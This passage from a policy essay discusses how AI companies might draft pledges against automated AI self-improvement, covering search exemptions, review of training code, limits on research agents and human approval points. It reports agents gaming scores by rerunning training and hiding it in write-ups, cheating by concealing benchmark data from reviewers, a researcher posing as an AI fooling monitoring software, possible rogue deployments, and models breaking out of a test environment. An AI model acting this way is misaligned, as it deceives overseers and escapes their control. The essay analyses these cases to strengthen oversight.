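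*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer result with agents that can also edit the procedure they use to propose edits. The system reached a median accuracy of 0.710 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, while a version with that procedure frozen scored 0.0. Part of the gap is trivial, since the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

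The evidence on feedback is therefore mixed. Putting improved agents in charge of the next round helped a great deal when the starting agent was crude, but made no measurable difference when the alternative was a product of two years' engineering. A company writing a pledge can't assume that these loops will accelerate or that they will always stall.

### What separates the cases

| Search | Could people list the options in advance? | Does the result go into the searcher? | Reported gain |
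|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | Yes | No, the result was an image classifier | Error 0.09 percentage points lower |
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training software | No, it could write new code in marked blocks | Yes, through the training of later Gemini models | Training time 1% lower |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No, it could rewrite its own code | Yes, in later rounds | Tasks solved on SWE-bench up from 20% to 50% |
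| AIDE², eight-day run | No, it could rewrite the inner agent's code | Not during the run | Grade up from 0.703 to 0.778 |

People set the goal in all four cases, so who sets the goal can't distinguish them. It still matters whether the search can alter its own score. In one AIDE² task, the scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The repair was sensible, but an agent that can repair its scoring script may also be able to make it more lenient.

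The search space is more useful, provided that "fixed" means people could have written down the options. Restricting an agent to editing a particular file is a much weaker limit, because a file can hold almost any program. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research system whose "genome" contains everything the system may change about itself. An auditor can use a record like this to see where the system can make changes, but the record doesn't limit what the system writes there.

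A pledge needs to define feedback into the searcher carefully, because a rule against any search that improves the searcher would cover Zoph and Le's 2016 experiment, in which the controller improved as it searched. However, the controller learnt only which of the listed choices scored well, and the finished image classifier couldn't design anything. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and doesn't count autoresearch as self-improvement because the agent is the same at the end of a run as at the start. In practice, whether a pledge covers a search should depend on where the company uses the results.

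The size of the gain per cycle matters for judging danger but is a poor test for an exemption. A company learns the gain only after the cycle ends, and nobody can convert a point of image error into a percentage of training time. A weak starting point also inflates the gain, and the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a deliberately simple agent. *Hyperagents* uses a better measure, called improvement@k. The tester holds the proposer fixed, lets it produce up to *k* new agents and records how far the best one beats the starting agent. Comparing the results for an old and a new proposer shows whether the searcher itself has improved, although the ignition test suggests that a reliable answer would need many expensive runs.

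### A one-sentence exemption

An exemption can combine the score, the list of options and the destination of the result:

> This pledge does not restrict an automated search that meets two conditions. First, employees set the scoring method before the search starts, and the search cannot change it. Second, either employees list every setting the search may vary and the permitted values of each, or the company does not use the result in, or to train, any AI system that proposes candidates for later searches.

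A search that falls outside this sentence is subject to the rest of the pledge, which might, for example, require human approval for a training run. The search is not automatically forbidden.

An auditor can check most of the exemption from records. A dated file can hold the settings, their permitted values and a copy of the scoring program, which the auditor can compare with the program that actually ran. Employees will often need to revise the score after seeing early results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers typically ran AlphaEvolve briefly, worked out why good scores didn't carry over to other measures, and then ran it again for longer. Each rerun should count as a new search with its own file. Tracing where a result goes is harder, because code spreads through shared libraries and an engineer who reads a search's output can reproduce the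 idea by hand without leaving a record.

Most ordinary tools remain exempt. The spam filter team can continue its work, and a developer can still tune listed settings for its largest model. Engineers have long used programs that try different block sizes to speed up matrix multiplication, and these programs remain exempt when people list the sizes. If AlphaEvolve writes a new rule for choosing the sizes, and the company uses that rule to train Gemini, the search is no longer exempt.

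The wording covers some useful safety work. Probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity, for instance to detect misuse. AlphaEvolve found a probe that closed about half the gap in test error between a basic probe and the best one available. If Google builds such a probe into Gemini, the search that found it probably isn't exempt, because Gemini proposes candidates for AlphaEvolve. A drafter could add an exception for monitoring tools that don't change the model's weights or scaffold.

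The exemption does not cover the loops that worry campaigners. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not qualify because each new agent may write the next one. The eight-day AIDE² run would qualify only if its agents couldn't touch the scoring scripts and its developers never used the result to propose rewrites, so the ignition test does not qualify. For A-Evolve-Training, which was both AutoML and a closed loop, the answer depends on whether people had listed every option and, if not, on what its developers do with the trained model. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is borderline because it frees computing power for every job in a data centre, including the training of Gemini. A drafter should state whether general infrastructure counts.

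The conditions also apply early enough. Employees must fix the score, and any list of settings, before the search begins. The condition on using the result applies before the company trains a model with it or installs it in an agent. A company that runs code-writing searches should therefore store their results separately until it decides how to use them, since an improved agent could otherwise be proposing changes within days.

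The pledge is easiest to evade by relabelling. A company could list a setting called "attention function" and give its permitted values as "any Python code". The pledge should therefore define a permitted value as a number within a stated range or a named item that already exists when the search starts. Two search systems that improved each other would still be covered, because the sentence applies to any AI system that proposes candidates. However, a company could stop calling the work a search. If an engineer asks a coding assistant for a faster training routine and accepts the first answer, there may be no score, list or series of candidates, yet the new routine speeds up the next model just as much.

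## Drawing the line at AI-written training code

A pledge could cover code that an AI system writes without any search by counting all AI-written code and taking effect when its share passes, say, 90%. This trigger is tempting because several developers already publicise such a share.

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

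Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. The figure had been 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reports that by October Pichai was saying the percentage was no longer relevant and that Google now tracked productivity and quality.

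OpenAI's figure is less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) attributes the 80% figure to Greg Brockman. But JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that coding agents went from writing "20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" during December, which could describe programmers in general. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* gives a figure of 99.8%, but that is the share of all AI output inside the company that comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it includes work for lawyers and recruiters.

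### What the percentage leaves out

The share of code written by AI depends on what a company counts. Anthropic's 80% covers lines merged into production. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. A pledge triggered at 85% would take effect only under the broader count.

Lines of code also differ in how much they affect training. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's customer-facing service a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Those fixes raised Claude's share of the code without changing how any model learns, whereas a single line in a reward function can change which answers training reinforces.

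The share of a company's code written by AI doesn't determine how closely people direct the work. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, but an engineer in that position can still specify each function, read the result and reject half of it. A closed loop is also possible when the share is low. A-Evolve-Training, which changed a model's data and training recipe for weeks without human involvement, could have run inside a company whose engineers wrote all the other code by hand.

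### How much progress extra code brings

More code does not bring proportionately more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

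Developers who had adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. Their data leave out internal software, which includes most training code, and the number of releases is a poor measure of model improvement. Still, lines of code would be a badly misleading measure of what these developers delivered.

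Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold rise implies for labour uplift. This is how many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to match what they do with AI. In the simplest version of the model, Kwa (2026) treats a researcher's output as

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If other work stays the same and code rises by a factor M, uplift is M^β. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time, which gives √8, or about 2.8. If it had taken a quarter, the answer would be 1.7.

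This formula assumes a particular degree to which extra code can replace other work, but Kwa found that varying this assumption barely changed the uplift. If extra code is worth little without more of the other work, researchers would spend less time coding, so coding speed would have to rise 23-fold to explain eight times as much code. That would free enough time to give an uplift of 2.75. If extra code replaces other work well, researchers would code for most of the day, so a fivefold rise in speed would be enough, and the uplift would be 2.9.

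The estimate depends more on whether a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, its eightfold rise is equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model that separates routine from high-stakes code gives an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because low-value code becomes so easy to produce. Overall AI progress speeds up by less than the labour uplift because it also depends on computing power.

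Under Kwa's square-root formula, 17 times as many lines from the GitHub developers would mean about four times as much output, but their releases rose by only 30%. The estimate for Anthropic could still be right, since the two groups do different work, but the gap suggests that anyone who infers productivity from lines of code needs to check the result against a second measure.

Experiments could supply one, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Kwa notes that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools they used are now far out of date.

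METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task times by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

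Asking staff is easier, but their answers are hard to trust. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a wider survey by METR (2026), METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

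### Reviewing the code that shapes a model

A narrower rule would let AI write any amount of code but require people to check the parts that determine what a successor model learns:

> An employee must review every change to code that sets rewards, selects or generates training data, runs evaluations or updates a model's weights. The company will not use the changed code on a successor model until the employee has approved it.

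An error in this code can pass into a successor model and then into the code that the successor writes.

The pledge has to define "code" broadly. If someone changes a grading model's instructions from "prefer correct answers" to "prefer convincing answers", the rewards change even though every program stays the same. The definition should include settings, data filters and instructions to models. The pledge should also apply when the company uses the code, since researchers run many scripts that they never merge into the main codebase.

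Automated searches need separate treatment because they can train too many networks for people to review each one. Zoph and Le's program, for example, trained 12,800. If a search is exempt because people have listed the settings it can try and fixed how they are scored, an employee can review the search program and the list once.

Some code that speeds up AI development falls outside the rule. AlphaEvolve's scheduling method for data centres doesn't affect what a model learns, so the company could adopt it, and many more like it, without anyone reading the code. An employee would have to review AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine, because it is part of the training program.

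### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as its engineers merge more code. If engineers used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes, eight times as much code would take eight hours to read as carefully. If only a tenth of that code fell under the narrower rule, that part would take 48 minutes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a company doesn't make room for code review. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it enters the codebase. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

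The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, and about half received only an approval without comment.

An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the proportion of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. But engineers undo a change only when they notice a fault in it. A reward function that slightly favours flattery could be harder to notice than a broken button, because customers may like the resulting model instead of complaining about it.

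In AI research, the developers who automate the most get the least code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some companies reject human review on principle. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

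A pledge therefore has to define review, starting with who does it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that people who handle AI-written pull requests are often steering the agent rather than assessing its work independently. An engineer who has spent hours getting an agent to produce a result has a reason to accept it, so the reviewer should be someone else who understands the part of the training system being changed.

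The reviewer should also record, in their own words, what the change does to the model's training and what could go wrong. Since an AI system could write that note too, an auditor should ask reviewers to explain a sample of approved changes unaided. The auditor could also plant a few faults in a test copy of the code and count how many the reviewers catch.

Automated checks can help reviewers but shouldn't count as approval. In a test on past changes, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Passing a test suite isn't enough either. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a standard coding benchmark.

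Above all, code must not be used until someone has reviewed it. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can skip it. For code that trains successor models, a pledge should require review of every change and cap how much code one person can approve in a day. If unreviewed code piles up, the company would have to add reviewers or delay the training run. Without that commitment, managers under pressure to launch a model will be tempted to treat a quick approval as a review.

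### The five tests

| Test | Trigger based on AI's share of code | Human review of sensitive code |
|---|---|---|
| Can an auditor check it in records? | Yes, if the pledge defines which lines count and how to attribute them | Logs show who approved a change, and interviews can test whether they understood it |
| Does it permit ordinary tools? | No. Autocomplete on a billing page counts towards the limit | Yes, but changes to training code take longer |
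| Does it cover the dangerous case? | No. A closed loop may change only a few settings | Partly. It stops unreviewed changes to training, but not automated gains in infrastructure |
| Does it apply early enough? | No. The company counts code after merging it | Yes. Review comes before use |
| Is it hard to evade by relabelling? | No. Adding files that ordinary software generates lowers AI's share | Only if "code" includes settings, scripts and instructions to models |

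The share also stops being informative as it nears 100%. At Anthropic it rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in 15 months, so any trigger below 80% would already apply to the company's present work. A higher trigger would leave at most 20 percentage points to register every change between today's practice and a closed loop.

The narrower rule still works when AI writes all the code. A company could evade it by moving a reward calculation into a shared library that it classifies as infrastructure, so auditors need to trace what a training run actually uses. The rule also doesn't cover research agents choosing all the experiments, which could happen even if an employee carefully read and approved every change.

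## Drawing the line at autonomous research agents

A pledge can restrict research agents with a capability trigger or a use trigger. A capability trigger, like the red line that scientists drew in Beijing, applies once agents reach a stated level of ability. A use trigger applies once the company gives agents a stated amount of freedom, whatever their test scores. Companies already use both kinds. OpenAI compares its models' abilities with those of a research assistant, and Anthropic has a reporting rule for large-scale autonomous research.

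### Measuring ability by the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

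METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled engineers to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A pledge has to state the success rate as well as the length, because the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b), which can be much shorter. If h is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 hours when b is 1 and only 2.5 hours when b is 0.5.

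In November 2026, METR published new results from a wider set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take people, doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

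The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of growth, that would shift the estimated date of crossing a pass mark by more than four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

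METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, because each is self-contained and a program can score the result. OpenAI's estimates of how agents perform on its own researchers' tasks are far lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

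Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, which adds uncertainty, but only a very large error would close the gap.

### Testing agents on research

Early tests of agents' research ability focused on engineering. In METR's RE-Bench, agents and human experts worked on seven machine-learning problems under time limits. In PostTrainBench, agents post-trained small models. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reported in March that the score of Anthropic's best model on PostTrainBench had risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. Both tests are now dated, but newer experiments confirm that agents do well when a program can score their work.

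In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score. It could also build on the other agents' results.

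Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean across several benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 34%, rather than the ordinary average of 47%. A method also failed if it clearly made the model less capable.

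The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, the researchers also tested ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

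Opus 4.8 did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

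The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, though most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their weaknesses were in judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it showed nearly all the same weaknesses. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

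Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human method. When a model trains on problems that a program can check, it usually learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The human method also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and has the model act as its own teacher.

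In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its own out of its write-up.

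### What happens to a single pass mark

Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers in one experiment and received two rejections in another. If a pledge took effect when "an AI system outperforms human researchers", the company and its critics could disagree about whether that had happened, and each could cite a careful study of the same model.

| Test | Possible pass mark | Result | Would the pledge apply? |
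|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Completes half of tasks that take a person a week | GPT-6 Astra is at about a working week | Yes, or very nearly |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Beats the best human idea | Opus 4.8 did so on all seven failures compared | Yes |
| OpenAI's own tasks | Completes half of tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46% | Not quite |
| Owen and Bye | Matches the human method's gain | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 | No |
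| Kirgis and colleagues | Writes a paper the experts would accept | Opus 4.8 scored 2 and 1 out of 6 | No |

Much of the difference comes from how easy the work is to score. When a score arrives within an hour, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best, and developers can use the same kind of score to train better agents. Nobody can quickly score the choice of a research question, because its value may take months to emerge. Still, a clear score doesn't guarantee success. Owen and Bye had one, but their agents had to improve on a strong method, which seems to have required a better idea than any the agents found.

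Agents may also be getting better at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. It also reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, where models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than "useful". A pledge that relied on human grading would have to settle in advance how good the work must be to pass.

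Agents' poor judgment would be reassuring only if AI progress depended on good judgment. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development requires open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If most of it is improving scores, agents could speed up development enormously even while failing every test of judgment. A pledge that applied only once agents passed the hardest test would then take effect too late, though it would already apply if the easiest test were used instead.

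Setting a separate threshold for each kind of research work would help. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. A company could promise tighter limits on computing power once agents run experiments well, and stricter human control over research plans once they choose questions well.

Any mark also needs a rule for when models become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The model had solved so much of the test that the estimate depended on a few very long tasks. If a pledge had set its mark at 40 hours, nobody could have told whether Opus 4.6 had reached it. METR later warned that figures above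 16 hours were unreliable, and it needed longer tasks to measure newer models.

Tests scored as a percentage can have a ceiling below 100%, because some of their questions are faulty. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, which Import AI (2026) regards as effectively the ceiling, so a score of 99% might be unreachable for any model. Other tests stop being valid because models learn the answers. By the time Epoch AI had written up its experiment, newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method.

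A capability trigger should therefore apply unless testing shows that the model is below the threshold. Under that rule, the upper limit of 66 hours would have triggered the 40-hour pledge. The company would also have to test its strongest internal model with good tools and a generous budget, since a weak scaffold can make a capable agent look harmless.

### Limiting what agents may do

GPT-5.6 Sol fell far short in Epoch AI's test, but OpenAI had already used it to help post-train a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder reports that Sol did this autonomously from a "fairly underspecified prompt". A pledge that applied only once Sol matched human researchers would have permitted this, whereas a limit on use could have covered it from the start. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left Sol's role out of the model's 81-page system card, so outsiders might not have known about it.

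Three limits are practical to measure: how long agents may work before a person reviews the results, how much computing they may use, and how many agents may run. The company can get the computing figure from the system that assigns chips to jobs. The number of agents matters because a hundred agents can do a great deal in an hour, and the count must include any helpers that an agent starts for itself.

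The fourth limit concerns who chooses the research question. OpenAI already sorts its agents' activity into six phases of research, including choosing directions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A pledge should require an employee to write down which model the project will change, what it should improve and how the company will measure success. An instruction such as "Make our next model better" would not qualify. This requirement is better than relying on the share of decisions that people make. By Anthropic's account, as The Decoder summarises it, people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, but those could include the few that matter most.

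The agents shouldn't keep these records themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. One of METR's researchers, playing an AI model, also disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. An auditor should therefore compare the agents' logs with the company's records of chip use and spending.

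Auditors must be able to publish what they find. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026 and disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. Publishing total hours and chip use would reveal less about Anthropic's methods, though rivals could still learn something from those figures.

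### A use limit with numbers

A use limit might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a company should set its own after measuring what its agents do now.

> An employee will write the question for every AI research project that agents carry out. Agents must stop after 24 hours, 120 agent-hours or 200 GPU-hours, whichever comes first, and may not resume until an employee has reviewed the results and approved the next stage. All projects together may use no more than 2,000 GPU-hours a day.

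An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. Five agents working for 48 hours, as in the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, use 240 agent-hours, so they would have to stop for review halfway through. Their 150 or so half-hour training runs add up to about 75 GPU-hours, well below the limit. Epoch AI's agents had 3,000 GPU-hours each, which would take 15 stages to use.

Under the limit, the six-day projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied would need five reviews before they ended. At the first review, a reviewer would have found that one agent had abandoned its exploration 19 hours earlier, and could have told it to resume with five days left. In that case, the limit might have improved the research.

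The daily total limits a company to ten full-sized stages a day. Without it, a company could split a large project into a hundred small ones and use 20,000 GPU-hours between reviews.

The limit would restrict how some researchers work now. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At the $4 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid, that would buy 5,750 agent-hours, or about 240 agents running for 24 hours. A researcher who used them all on projects under this clause would have to carry out 48 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would fill an eight-hour workday, so the company would have to hire reviewers or run fewer agents. Newer models may cost more per hour, in which case the same budget would buy fewer agent-hours and require fewer reviews.

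Under this clause, an engineer can still use an agent for ordinary tasks, such as fixing a bug or watching a training run, because these don't start a research project. The pledge would need to define "research project" so that a company couldn't describe every experiment as maintenance. The clause also applies early, since agents must stop before they use up their allowance. People would still need to review training code, because someone could approve a stage's results without noticing a change to a reward function.

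Fixed limits become looser as agents improve. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents will finish tasks about ten times as long within a year, and they will do much more research in 24 unreviewed hours. Capability tests are useful for tightening the limits, even though they are a poor way to decide when a whole pledge takes effect. A company can apply its use limits from the first day and promise to halve them whenever an agent passes a stated test threshold.

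### Should safety research be exempt?

Companies can find and fix faults in their models only as fast as human researchers' time allows, so strict limits on agents could slow safety work. Human researchers also cost much more than agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid theirs $150 an hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives safety as one reason to build an automated AI researcher, since the same system could work on alignment, which is research into making AI systems behave as people intend.

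That overlap also makes an exemption easy to abuse. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks in the ten-failure experiments with programming benchmarks, the same agents could use the same search to make a model more capable. Even the original goals serve both purposes, because a model that invents fewer facts and games fewer tests is safer, a better product, and a more useful research agent.

Agents can already do some of the automatic patching that Clune wants. In a further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Sonnet 5 to post-train an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. An exemption for anything labelled safety would let a company run that process on every new model and adopt the results without asking anyone.

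*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could go wrong even if the agents never tried to sabotage it. Much alignment work involves vague tasks that people find hard to check, so agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and the company would then trust a model it shouldn't. The ten-failure experiments avoided much of this problem because they used faults with established tests, but 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs still involved cheating, such as hiding the use of benchmark data from an automated reviewer.

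An exemption can depend on the test and on where the results go, instead of on the purpose:

> The limits on hours and computing do not apply to agents that reduce a named safety failure, provided that employees choose the tests in advance, the agents train only models that the company neither sells nor uses to develop AI, and an employee approves any use of the results on another model.

The experiments on small open models would qualify, but an employee would have to review each stage of the one on Opus 4.8, which would not. Research on questions that have no established test, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its real goals, would not qualify either. Safety researchers may need the most help with these questions, and they could still use agents, but with regular reviews.

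The exemption also needs a check on capability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that clearly made a model less capable. A pledge should add the opposite test, so that a safety project loses the exemption if it clearly raises a model's scores in programming or mathematics.

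## Drawing the line at training runs without human approval

Under the limits on research agents, a team of agents could still retrain a small model, test it and start using it within one 24-hour stage. By the time an employee reviewed the stage, the new model might already be helping to plan the next one. A pledge can prevent this by requiring a person's approval at fixed points in the cycle.

### What closes the loop

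In a fully automated cycle, a developer's current model (Mₙ), or a group of AI systems that includes it, proposes a change. Training with that change produces a successor, Mₙ₊₁. AI systems evaluate Mₙ₊₁, which then begins working on AI development and proposing changes for Mₙ₊₂. The loop is closed if no employee makes a decision between Mₙ's proposal and Mₙ₊₁'s first use in AI development.

Read literally, this means that a loop with one human decision anywhere in the cycle is not closed. A company could automate everything except a weekly click to approve deployment and truthfully deny that it ran a closed loop. A pledge therefore has to specify which decisions people must make.

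| Decision the company refuses to automate | What AI systems may still do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the change | Suggest changes, then train, test and install the one a person picks | Try out their own ideas overnight |
| Starting the training run | Choose the change, prepare the code and data, test and install the result | Commit chips to a run |
| Accepting the test results | Train any number of candidates, run the tests and mark them | Declare a successor good enough to use |
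| Putting the successor to work | Everything up to that point | Give the successor any task outside its tests, including internal ones |

Accepting the results and putting the model to work are separate decisions, because a model that passes its tests as a customer chatbot may still be a poor choice for a job with access to the company's training systems.

If a pledge could require only one approval, it should be the last one, before a new model is put to use, because a model that is never used can't build a successor. But that approval comes too late for some dangers. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. A second approval, before large training runs start, gives someone a chance to ask whether the test environment is secure.

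Requiring approval of every proposed change would be much more expensive. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner set to work on safety failures made roughly 150 attempts at each in 48 hours. At ten minutes per approval, a person would have spent 25 hours on proposals that mostly came to nothing. A workable rule could instead read as follows, again with an illustrative number:

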